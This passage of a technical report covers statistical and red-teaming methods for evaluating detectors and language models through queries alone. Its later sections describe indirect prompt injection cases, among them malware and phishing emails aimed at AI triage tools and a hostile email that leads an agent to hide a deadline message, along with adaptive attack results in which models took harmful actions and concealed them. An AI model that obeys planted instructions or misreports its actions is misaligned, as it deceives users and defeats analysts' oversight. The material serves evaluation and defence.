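| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

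These figures assume that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unacceptable one. If nobody can run more than 100,000 tests, and an unacceptable model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then passing every test can't even halve the odds that the model is unacceptable. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger test sets for such rare failures and look for other kinds of evidence.

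Kaur also compares a result with no failures to a result with one. The two carry equal weight when *p* is about ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)), which for 520 tests is 1 in 750. When *p* is lower, the single failure is stronger evidence. At 1 in 100,000, it almost doubles the odds that the model is unacceptable, while 520 clean results barely change them. When *p* is higher, the clean result is stronger evidence, and at 1% Kaur gives it 1.4 times the weight of one failure. Both results favour the model at that rate, because an unacceptable model would fail about five times in 520 tests and an acceptable one two or three times. A single failure counts against the model only if *p* is below about 1 in 375.

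All this concerns how often a model fails. If the question is whether it can fail in a particular way at all, one failure that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive, and clean results add almost no evidence.

The formula also covers red teams that adapt their attacks. The two failure rates are then the team's chances of success against an unacceptable model and against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, a team beats 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unacceptable fall ninefold. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If another team beats 90% of unacceptable models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns by that team are weaker evidence than one by the first. Both teams have a 90% attack success rate, so readers can't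 judge from that figure alone what a failure means. To learn that, evaluators have to test the team on models already known to be acceptable or unacceptable. Kaur notes that laboratories often have suitable models but almost never publish the results of such tests.

Kaur checked eight public test suites against these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to limit a model with a 1% failure rate to a 5% chance of passing every item. The largest has 2,100 items, which is too few for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that failure rate would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more items. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With the eight suites, that chance ranged from 15% to 59%.

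The audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates, so it doesn't assess the quality of the questions. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, for example, counts refusals of harmless requests.

Kaur's results assume that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. Counting borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate, so a test set that was too small under the old rule may be large enough. For a detector, the scoring rule includes the threshold and the definition of a threat. Because trials must be roughly independent, a hundred probes from one expert count as a single trial if each builds on the last.

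### Repeated faces and small groups

The 3,914 clean searches used photographs of at most 401 volunteers, roughly ten searches per person. Software that matches someone to a stranger in one photograph may well do so in the next. In the laboratory's live-camera test, three volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts. If every search for the same person had the same outcome, the 3,914 searches would amount to 401 trials, and the upper bound would rise from 0.077% to 0.74%.

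The answer is usually between these extremes. Survey statisticians divide the number of tests by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of tests per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten tests per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 3,914 searches are worth about 2,060 independent ones. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly. The same problem arises with malware, because ten variants of one program are much less informative than ten unrelated programs.

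Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated face-matching tests with 50 people and five images of each. Comparing every image with every other gives more than 30,000 pairs of different people, but all the pairs come from the same 50 people. Confidence intervals that treated the pairs as independent were too narrow, and in one example they made one of two equally accurate algorithms look worse. Two resampling methods from the face recognition literature also gave intervals that were too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for error rates near zero, adjusted for the repeated use of the same people.

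A published result can also leave the unit of counting unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluation judged more harmful than a refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate of harmful responses, which matters because users receive individual responses.

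Small groups need samples of their own. Ten thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall failure rate, but for a group that makes up 2% of those tests, the bound is 1.5%. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It could meet that limit on average while missing dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate, if it almost never missed light-skinned people. The requirement therefore has to hold for each group.

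More groups also mean more chances of error. If a reviewer calculates ten independent bounds at 95% confidence, the risk that at least one is too low can be as high as 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the reviewer can use 99.5% confidence for each group. A bound of 1 in 1,000 then requires about 5,300 tests without a failure per group, up from 2,995.

### Weighting tests by live use

These bounds apply only to the population of inputs the tester sampled from. If a detector fails on a kind of file that is rare in the test but common in live mail, no number of clean results will reveal its live failure rate. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. But the real requests came from ordinary users, and the test prompts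 may be closer to what attackers send.

Wiesbrock shows how much the mix of inputs can matter with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the right figure is 90.7%. Both testers could have found it by weighting their results:

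overall failure rate = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the share of live inputs in class *i* and *pᵢ* is the failure rate in that class.

Suppose a company tests a malware detector on equal numbers of infected documents, scripts and password-protected archives, and the detector misses 1% of the documents, 4% of the scripts and 30% of the archives. The average miss rate is 11.7%. If documents make up 80% of the malware the company receives, scripts 15% and archives 5%, the weighted miss rate is 2.9%.

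Real operating domains have many more classes. Wiesbrock proposes describing them with a model that lists the conditions a system may meet, such as the weather, signals and track types for a driverless train. Experts estimate how common each condition is and how some conditions depend on others. Algorithms then calculate a probability for each combination, and testers draw cases in those proportions or reweight existing tests. The experts should keep dividing the classes until failures are equally likely throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice but argues that a rough model is better than none.

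Weighting can't make up for too few tests. If a class makes up half of live inputs but only 30 of 10,000 tests, its failure rate could be as high as 9.5% even if every test passed, enough to add almost five percentage points to the overall rate. Attackers also choose their inputs, so once they learn that the company's detector misses 30% of archives, they will send more archives, and the 2.9% will no longer hold. Weights are more reliable for harmless traffic. For threats, the company should also report the miss rate of the worst class.

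Attackers can also try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated what can be claimed about an AI agent that fails every test of the steps in a dangerous task. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each. If each failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support that claim for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in testing, which the tests do not check.

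### When failures must be extremely rare

The same arithmetic limits what testing can show about aircraft control software. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

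They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how much the failure rate drops with each repair. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

The other is to combine several versions of the program, written by separate teams, and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Similarly, two malware scanners that each miss 1% of files will together miss 1 in 10,000 only if their misses are independent. A file that is hard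 for one scanner is often hard for the other, so the buyer should test the pair together.

Butler and Finelli counted hours of flight, but a malware detector might scan a file in a tenth of a second. At that speed, a thousand machines could run three billion tests in three and a half days. The hard part is finding three billion different files that represent live traffic and labeling them correctly. If one label in a million is wrong, the test will contain about 3,000 wrong labels, far too many to support a claim about one failure in a billion. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long simulated tests of safety-critical software feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns the test equipment and the method for deciding whether an answer is right.

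### What earlier evidence can add

A reviewer usually has some evidence before testing begins, such as the vendor's record or an earlier version's years of good performance. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with test results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used it to work out what an observer should conclude from a period without failures. If the observer has no prior knowledge and the software has run without failure for *t*₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours or begin with strong grounds for confidence.

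Those grounds are hard to quantify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who can say only "I am 80% confident" that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial statements by adopting the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with them. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, a demanding target, and let *b* be the tolerable rate. The pessimistic assumption is that a detector that meets the target only just meets it, and that any other detector is only just above the tolerable rate. After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the rate is no higher than *b* is

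θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

Suppose the tolerable failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor is 80% confident that the true rate is at most 1 in 10,000. About 1,730 tests without a failure would then make the assessor 95% confident that the detector's failure rate is tolerable. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence would need about 3,270. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high prior confidence could make testing self-driving cars feasible. But if the tolerable rate is 1 in a billion, an assessor who starts 80% confident that the true rate is at most 1 in 10 billion still needs 1.7 billion tests without a failure.

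The assessor also needs a basis for the 80%. If a vendor's last *n* products all met a standard and the assessor knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will meet it at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three successes would give 80%. But showing by testing alone that each of those products failed no more than once in 10,000 inputs would have taken about 30,000 tests of each without a failure. The new product must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Formal proofs help less than they might because a proof applies to a description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

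Access to source code can provide firmer evidence. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a small program for which a logical solver can prove that 99.4% of expected inputs are safe, so testers need to sample only the rest. A reviewer with only query access has no code to analyse, and the paper's implementation handles only simple integer arithmetic, so it cannot be applied to most modern detectors.

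The Bayesian calculation can also give unexpected results when the assessor doubts that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long clean record can eventually lower it, because an unreliable system whose results come in streaks can also produce a long run of successes. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures justified more confidence than a perfect one. In general, though, each failure meant the assessor needed many more tests.

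In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate before deployment depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They objected to readers who had attributed to them a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, the authorities can decline to deploy the system or openly accept a higher risk, at least for its early years in use.

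## Robustness testing and red-teaming through queries alone

A face matcher that recognises nearly everyone in clear photographs may do much worse in rain, and a malware detector that catches last month's files may miss the same files after their author alters them. A reviewer with only query access can test a model's robustness to such changes by asking three questions. Does the model still work under ordinary degradation, such as blur or a new file format? How often does a random change of limited size alter its output? Can an adversary who studies the model get a threat past it? A model that does well on the first two tests may still be easy to fool, because an adversary deliberately searches for its weak points.

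### Ordinary degradation

The simplest test is to change an input in a way that should not change the answer, and see whether the answer changes. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. A tester slightly blurs a photograph, saves a document in a newer format or reorders the fields of a security log, then sends both versions to the detector. If it flags one and clears the other, at least one answer is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which. The method therefore works on inputs that nobody has labelled, such as a week of live mail. It can't replace a labelled test, because a detector that cleared everything would pass.

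Some changes to an input should change the model's output. For example, if a tester adds a known malicious file to an archive of fifty harmless ones, the detector should raise an alarm.

With labelled inputs, the tester can also measure how much each kind of degradation harms performance. Suppose a face matcher recognises 974 of 1,000 people on a watchlist from clear photographs and 930 after moderate blurring. It now misses 50 people it recognised before and, by luck, recognises 6 it had missed. If blur made no difference, gains and losses would be about equal, and a split of 50 to 6 would almost never happen by chance. Repeating the test with increasing blur shows where the miss rate passes the tolerable limit, and the reviewer can write that point into the operating domain, for instance as a minimum face size in pixels. The tester should also blur photographs of people who are not on the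 watchlist, to measure the effect on false alarms.

A person needs to check the altered inputs, because heavy blur can remove the information anyone would need to recognise a face. Artificial degradation may also differ from real degradation. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of live cameras, the recognition rate varied between filming days, and a tester who only blurred studio portraits could miss the cause.

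Language models can react to changes that a human reader would hardly notice. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which small changes in syntax made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. If a model ranks security alerts, a tester can reword or shuffle the alerts and check that the urgent ones stay at the top.

Testing a model on inputs with ordinary degradation can also reveal weaknesses that attackers use. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping or blurring images, rather than mathematical optimisation.

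### Random change within a stated bound

A regulator may want one number that covers a whole range of small changes. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl propose a way to obtain it. The regulator publishes the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of changes to which it applies, for example changes of at most 4% in any pixel's brightness. Levy and Perl regard the acceptable probability as a value judgement that, like a speed limit, reflects the accident rate a society will tolerate. The developer then estimates the actual failure probability with a procedure called RoMA.

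Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the procedure for image classifiers. It has four steps:

1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies, all within the stated range.
2. Send each copy to the model and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong label. This is usually the runner-up score.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, replace each score *x* with (*x*^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the scores as close to normal as possible, and check again. If they still don't fit, report no result.
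4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed a chosen limit.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of a small photograph and counted a copy as a failure if the model gave any wrong label a score above 0.6. The highest wrong-label score for each copy averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The 0.6 limit is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 4% of altered copies would fail, assuming the scores are normally distributed.

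RoMA needs a model's scores but not access to its internals, so testers can't use it on a service that returns only labels. It uses near misses as well as failures, so it can require fewer queries. A tester who only counts failures needs about 30,000 results without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, whereas Levy and Katz used 1,000 copies per photograph in most of their experiments.

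This saving depends on the curve being accurate beyond the range of the data. A thousand scores can show whether typical results fit a normal curve, but they reveal little about events much rarer than 1 in 1,000. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the limit must be six standard deviations above the average. If the true spread were 5% wider than estimated, the real failure rate would be more than five times higher. Scores that aren't normal can also pass the check for normality, especially when the sample is small.

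The scores often fail that check at first. Before the transformation, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 photographs that Levy and Katz tested gave normally distributed scores. After it, the procedure returned a result for about 90% of the photographs. A reviewer should find out what happened to the rest, because leaving them out of the average could hide the inputs on which the model behaves most erratically. Average failure rates also varied by category, at 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks.

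In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) applied RoMA to two versions of BERT, a small language model, that classified sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not fit a normal distribution even after the transformation. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact rates, but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until the scores fit, and flagging what the certificate leaves out. For an email detector, that could mean leaving out typing errors, which are among the most common changes in real email.

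*Bounding the Black Box* also relies on a comparison between RoMA and exact counting, an algorithm that divides up the whole range of inputs and calculates exactly what share of it fails. Levy and colleagues found that RoMA came within one percentage point of the exact result on all six of the small artificial networks for which exact counting finished within 24 hours. But those networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.35% of inputs, so the comparison did not test how well RoMA predicts rare failures. At such rates, counting failures in 10,000 random samples would be about as accurate as RoMA. An error of one percentage point would be far too large if the tolerable failure rate were 1 in 1,000. Exact counting ran out of time on all five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, so there were no exact results to check RoMA's estimates against, although *Bounding the Black Box* suggests that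 the comparison covered such networks.

To cover a whole category of inputs, Levy and Perl average the results for many correctly classified examples and add a margin for sampling error. They take the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which at 99% confidence gives

margin = √(ln 100 / (2*n*)),

where *n* is the number of examples. A margin of 1 in 1,000 requires 2.3 million examples, each with its own set of altered copies. A tester could support the same limit much more cheaply by drawing a random example, altering it once at random, and repeating this 4,603 times without a failure. That method doesn't assume normal scores.

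Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's emergency braking system, which uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it between glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

Σ *wᵢ* × P(failure | condition *i*) ≤ 10⁻⁹,

where *wᵢ* reflects how often the car meets condition *i*. The case study explains the steps but contains no measurements, and it doesn't give the number of images needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number would be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The limit is also per hour, while RoMA measures failures per image, and a camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour.

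The procedure starts only from correctly classified inputs, so a malware detector could miss 7% of files and still get an excellent robustness score on the other 93%. Levy and Perl also explicitly exclude malicious attacks from what the certificate covers. That makes sense for lens scratches and sensor noise, but an attacker needs to find only one change that fools a detector, even if such changes are one in a billion.

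### A guarantee against any small change

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee that also covers deliberate changes, provided they are small enough. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, sends them all to the detector and adopts the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

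*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer, and *p*₂ is an upper bound on the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on the normal curve. If there are only two possible answers, the formula becomes *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*₁).

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and 299 noisy copies of a photograph all receive the same answer. We can then be 95% confident that at least 99% of all such copies would receive that answer, so the radius *R* is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Even if 100,000 copies all received the same answer, the radius would rise only to about 1.0.

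*R* limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. An attacker who changed them all equally would reach a radius of 0.58 after altering each by 0.0015, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Patterned glasses or a turned head would change the picture far more.

The guarantee holds within the radius whatever the attacker knows, because it rests on a theorem rather than on failed attempts to break the detector. But it applies only to the majority answer for that one input, so the user has to run hundreds of queries per decision and gets no guarantee about the detector's ordinary answers. If the majority answer is wrong, the guarantee means only that it will stay wrong. NIST adds that the method usually certifies only some inputs and tends to reduce accuracy. Researchers have limited the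 loss of accuracy by putting a model that removes noise in front of an ordinary classifier. A buyer could try this without access to the detector's weights. The standard method suits images much better than software, because random changes to a program's bytes usually stop it from running.

### Specifying an attacker

Larger changes have no such guarantee, so the reviewer has to have people or programs attack the detector. Because no one can test every possible attacker, the result means little unless the reviewer states which kind the test represents. NIST classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to get a threat past the detector, make the detector unusable or extract private information from it. Reviewers naturally concentrate on missed threats, but an attacker with only query access can also disable a detector by sending inputs that take very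 long to process.

A specification for the company that wants to scan its mail for malware might look like this:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver a working malicious attachment without raising an alarm |
| Knowledge | Knows which product the company uses, but not its weights or training data |
| Feedback | Learns whether the system blocked each file, but not its score |
| Queries | At most 1,000 |
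| Allowed changes | Anything that leaves the file able to do the same harm |
| Success | The file passes at the company's own threshold, with the rest of the mail system running |

The result of a test can depend on how many queries the testers make. According to NIST, recent methods typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, so a test that stops after 50 reveals little about a service that anyone can subscribe to. Reporting the attacker's success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries is more useful. Limiting queries to the live service may not hinder attackers much, since they can practise on their own copy of the product or on a similar model, and attacks that work on one model often work on another.

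An altered input must also still work as an attack. NIST reports that methods designed for images can produce impossible results when researchers apply them to network traffic or programs. A red team should therefore run every altered file in an isolated environment and count it only if it still does what the original did. To test a face matcher, someone has to wear the disguise in front of the real camera, at several angles and in different light. A limit on the size of the change would be too strict for malware, however, because a malicious program doesn't have to resemble its earlier version.

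Many attackers use no machine learning. NIST reports that ID.me, which checks identities for American state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of somebody else. Federal prosecutors later described a man who used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A red team for an identity check should therefore include people who try ordinary disguises. Neither these testers nor the specialists are likely to find a hidden trigger that somebody planted during training.

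### Hostile instructions in the material under inspection

A language model that examines emails, files or security alerts may obey instructions that an attacker has written into them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it happens because the developer's instructions and the material under inspection usually reach the model as one combined input, and nothing reliably separates them.

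Attackers have begun to use prompt injection against security tools. In June, *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a backdoor for Apple computers, which researchers at SentinelLabs linked to North Korea, used it against AI tools that sort suspicious files. In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a comment in malicious code meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse the code. By October, there were enough such techniques that Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, gave them a collective name, "AI-analysis evasion". These cases don't show how often the attacks succeed.

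To test for this weakness, a reviewer can add a planted instruction to copies of known malicious emails and compare the model's answers with and without it. The reviewer should do the same with harmless emails to see whether the planted text causes false alarms. The model may also refuse to answer, return nothing or run out of time. If the surrounding software treats any of these as "no threat found", the attacker has succeeded without changing the model's verdict. The reviewer therefore has to follow each test email through to the analyst's queue.

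Some models can also act, for example by closing an alert or moving a message, and may describe those actions falsely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hostile email tells the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the summary looks normal, so testers need to check the record of the model's actions.

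### Attacks that adapt to the detector

The easiest way to test a model's resistance to attack is to replay a fixed set of known attacks. Failing the test shows a real weakness, but passing is weak evidence of safety, because the attacks worked on some earlier system, the vendor may have trained the new one to resist them, and a real attacker who fails will try something else.

CAISI compared existing and new attacks on an AI agent running on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing test set hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test's tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Without held-back tasks, a team could fit its attacks to the quirks of particular test items. The new attacks also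 worked in three other simulated workplaces, which suggests that an attacker wouldn't need to know much about the victim's setting.

The model is now old, but the same problem affects published defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

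CAISI also repeated its attacks, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Across five tasks, the attacks' average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail. The observed 80% therefore suggests that some attacks failed much more consistently than others. Reviewers should measure the effect of repeated attempts instead of calculating it from the average success rate for one attempt. They should also report each task separately, since the five ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

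A buyer that can't afford its own red team can make its fixed set of attacks as demanding as possible by choosing ones that have beaten the most robust models available. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks that had beaten robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

### Reporting what a red team did

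In a red-teaming competition that CAISI analysed and Dziemian and colleagues describe in detail, participants tried to hijack models of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation with hostile instructions.

| Item | What the competition reported |
|---|---|
| Target | 13 models in 41 scenarios, most models with extended reasoning switched off |
| Attacker's knowledge | The conversation so far and the exact action to cause, but not the full definitions of the model's tools |
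| Attacker's control | A fixed part of one email, file, web page or similar source, with no chance to follow up |
| Effort | 464 people over three weeks, with $40,000 in prizes |
| Attempts | 271,588, not counting exact duplicates |
| Success | In most scenarios, the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this |

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submitted for judging, so a report has to state which total it uses. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker would succeed about once every 200 attempts on average. These rates also depend on who took part, and Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

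For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in step with the number of attempts until the competition's time ran out. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to attacks of this kind, because participants knew more than most real attackers would. That is a reasonable point about knowledge, but participants would probably have found more attacks with more time. The 8,648 successes also represent fewer separate weaknesses, since slightly different versions of one attack each count.

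A red team should set its stopping rule in advance and report when it found each new weakness. Suppose two teams each spend 200 hours on a detector and find four weaknesses. One finds all four in the first 15 hours and nothing afterwards. The other finds its fourth in hour 180, which suggests that more testing would soon find a fifth. If a team stops at its first success, its report can show that the detector is vulnerable and how long the attack took, but it can't give a reliable failure rate. If the vendor can end the exercise at any time, a clean result may mean only that the vendor ended it early.

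The report should also give the detector's version and threshold, the team's experience, and the kinds of attack the team left out for lack of time or permission. It should include the team's record against models of known quality. Kaur argues that readers need this record to judge how much to trust a clean result.

If the vendor repairs a weakness, the team needs to try new attacks on the new version, because replaying the old ones would turn them into a fixed test set. The reviewer should also repeat the ordinary performance tests, because vendors often harden a model by training it on successful attacks, and NIST warns that this usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

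## What output testing cannot reveal, and what further access adds

Every check described so far requires only query access. Vendors are usually reluctant to give more, so a buyer who asks for the weights or the training records needs to know what these would add to the review.

### The argument for more than queries

Casper and colleagues argue that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions. An upper confidence bound on the miss rate, for example, assumes that live inputs resemble the test inputs. Testers can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss failures they didn't anticipate.

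Queries also test the whole product rather than the model alone. A malware scanning service might compare each file with a list of known threats before running its model. If all the test files are on that list, the service will catch every one, and the tester will learn nothing about how the model handles new malware.

An auditor with white-box access can examine the model on its own and use its gradients to attack it more effectively. Even attacks on closed models often start with a model whose weights are available. Researchers craft an input that makes that model fail, then try it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. An auditor with white-box access can also alter a model's activations instead of its input. Some failures are easier to provoke this way, so a model that withstands such changes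 has passed a harder test.

Activations can also show what information a model has available. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a language model tailors its answers to the user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for signs of flattery, but one with white-box access can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model probably doesn't encode the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. A reviewer could use the same method to check whether a model that ranks security alerts encodes which department an alert came from.

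White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short period of further training. A small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training, so auditors use fine-tuning to look for abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Fine-tuning matters mainly for general-purpose models. For a simple detector, reading the weights may be enough. Someone who could see the weights of Drebin, the Android malware detector, would quickly notice that it relies on the web address of Google's store.

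Documentation can show an auditor where to look. If a vendor's internal tests covered office documents thoroughly and scripts hardly at all, the auditor can concentrate on scripts. If the people who labelled the training data all came from one country, the auditor can look for biases they may have shared. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. Access to the data also helps auditors investigate whether somebody has planted misleading examples in it.

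Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may create undeserved trust in a product. They worry that query-only audits will become the accepted norm, partly because companies lobby for them. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

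### The argument for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the trained model. Developers can train many different models on the same data, or with the same training procedure or network design, and those models may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Only the trained model shows how the product behaves. Cen and Alur compare querying the model to crash-testing a car, and access to its weights to both crash-testing the car and inspecting its parts.

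They also see practical advantages. Queries don't expose trade secrets or private training data. An auditor can run the same test on products from several vendors, and run it again after a vendor redesigns its model. Auditors can also use queries to test how a model handles situations that haven't arisen yet, and running them doesn't always take technical expertise.

Cen and Alur still see value in other kinds of access, such as access to the training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts, which promoted emotional content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop that weighting.

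The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur say that queries are not always sufficient, and that auditors cannot use them to learn a developer's intentions or working practices. Casper and colleagues want auditors to keep using queries, which white-box access also allows. The papers differ on how much more access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the public needs closer scrutiny, and think safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to roughly that posed by the developer's own staff. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a large-scale procedure to every system, and they worry more about lost trade secrets and attackers who exploit what an audit exposes.

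The two papers also disagree about how far to trust a model's answers. Cen and Alur write that the results of a query audit are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. They contrast this with human recruiters, who can easily hide their preferences during an audit. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Cen and Alur list manipulation by developers as a problem for future work, so their guarantee holds only if the vendor delivers the model that the auditor queried and that model treats test inputs like any others.

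A company buying a detector needs to run attachments through it to find out what share of the company's malicious attachments it will miss, and documentation can't replace that test. Querying the detector is much less useful for finding out whether someone who helped build it can get a file past it.
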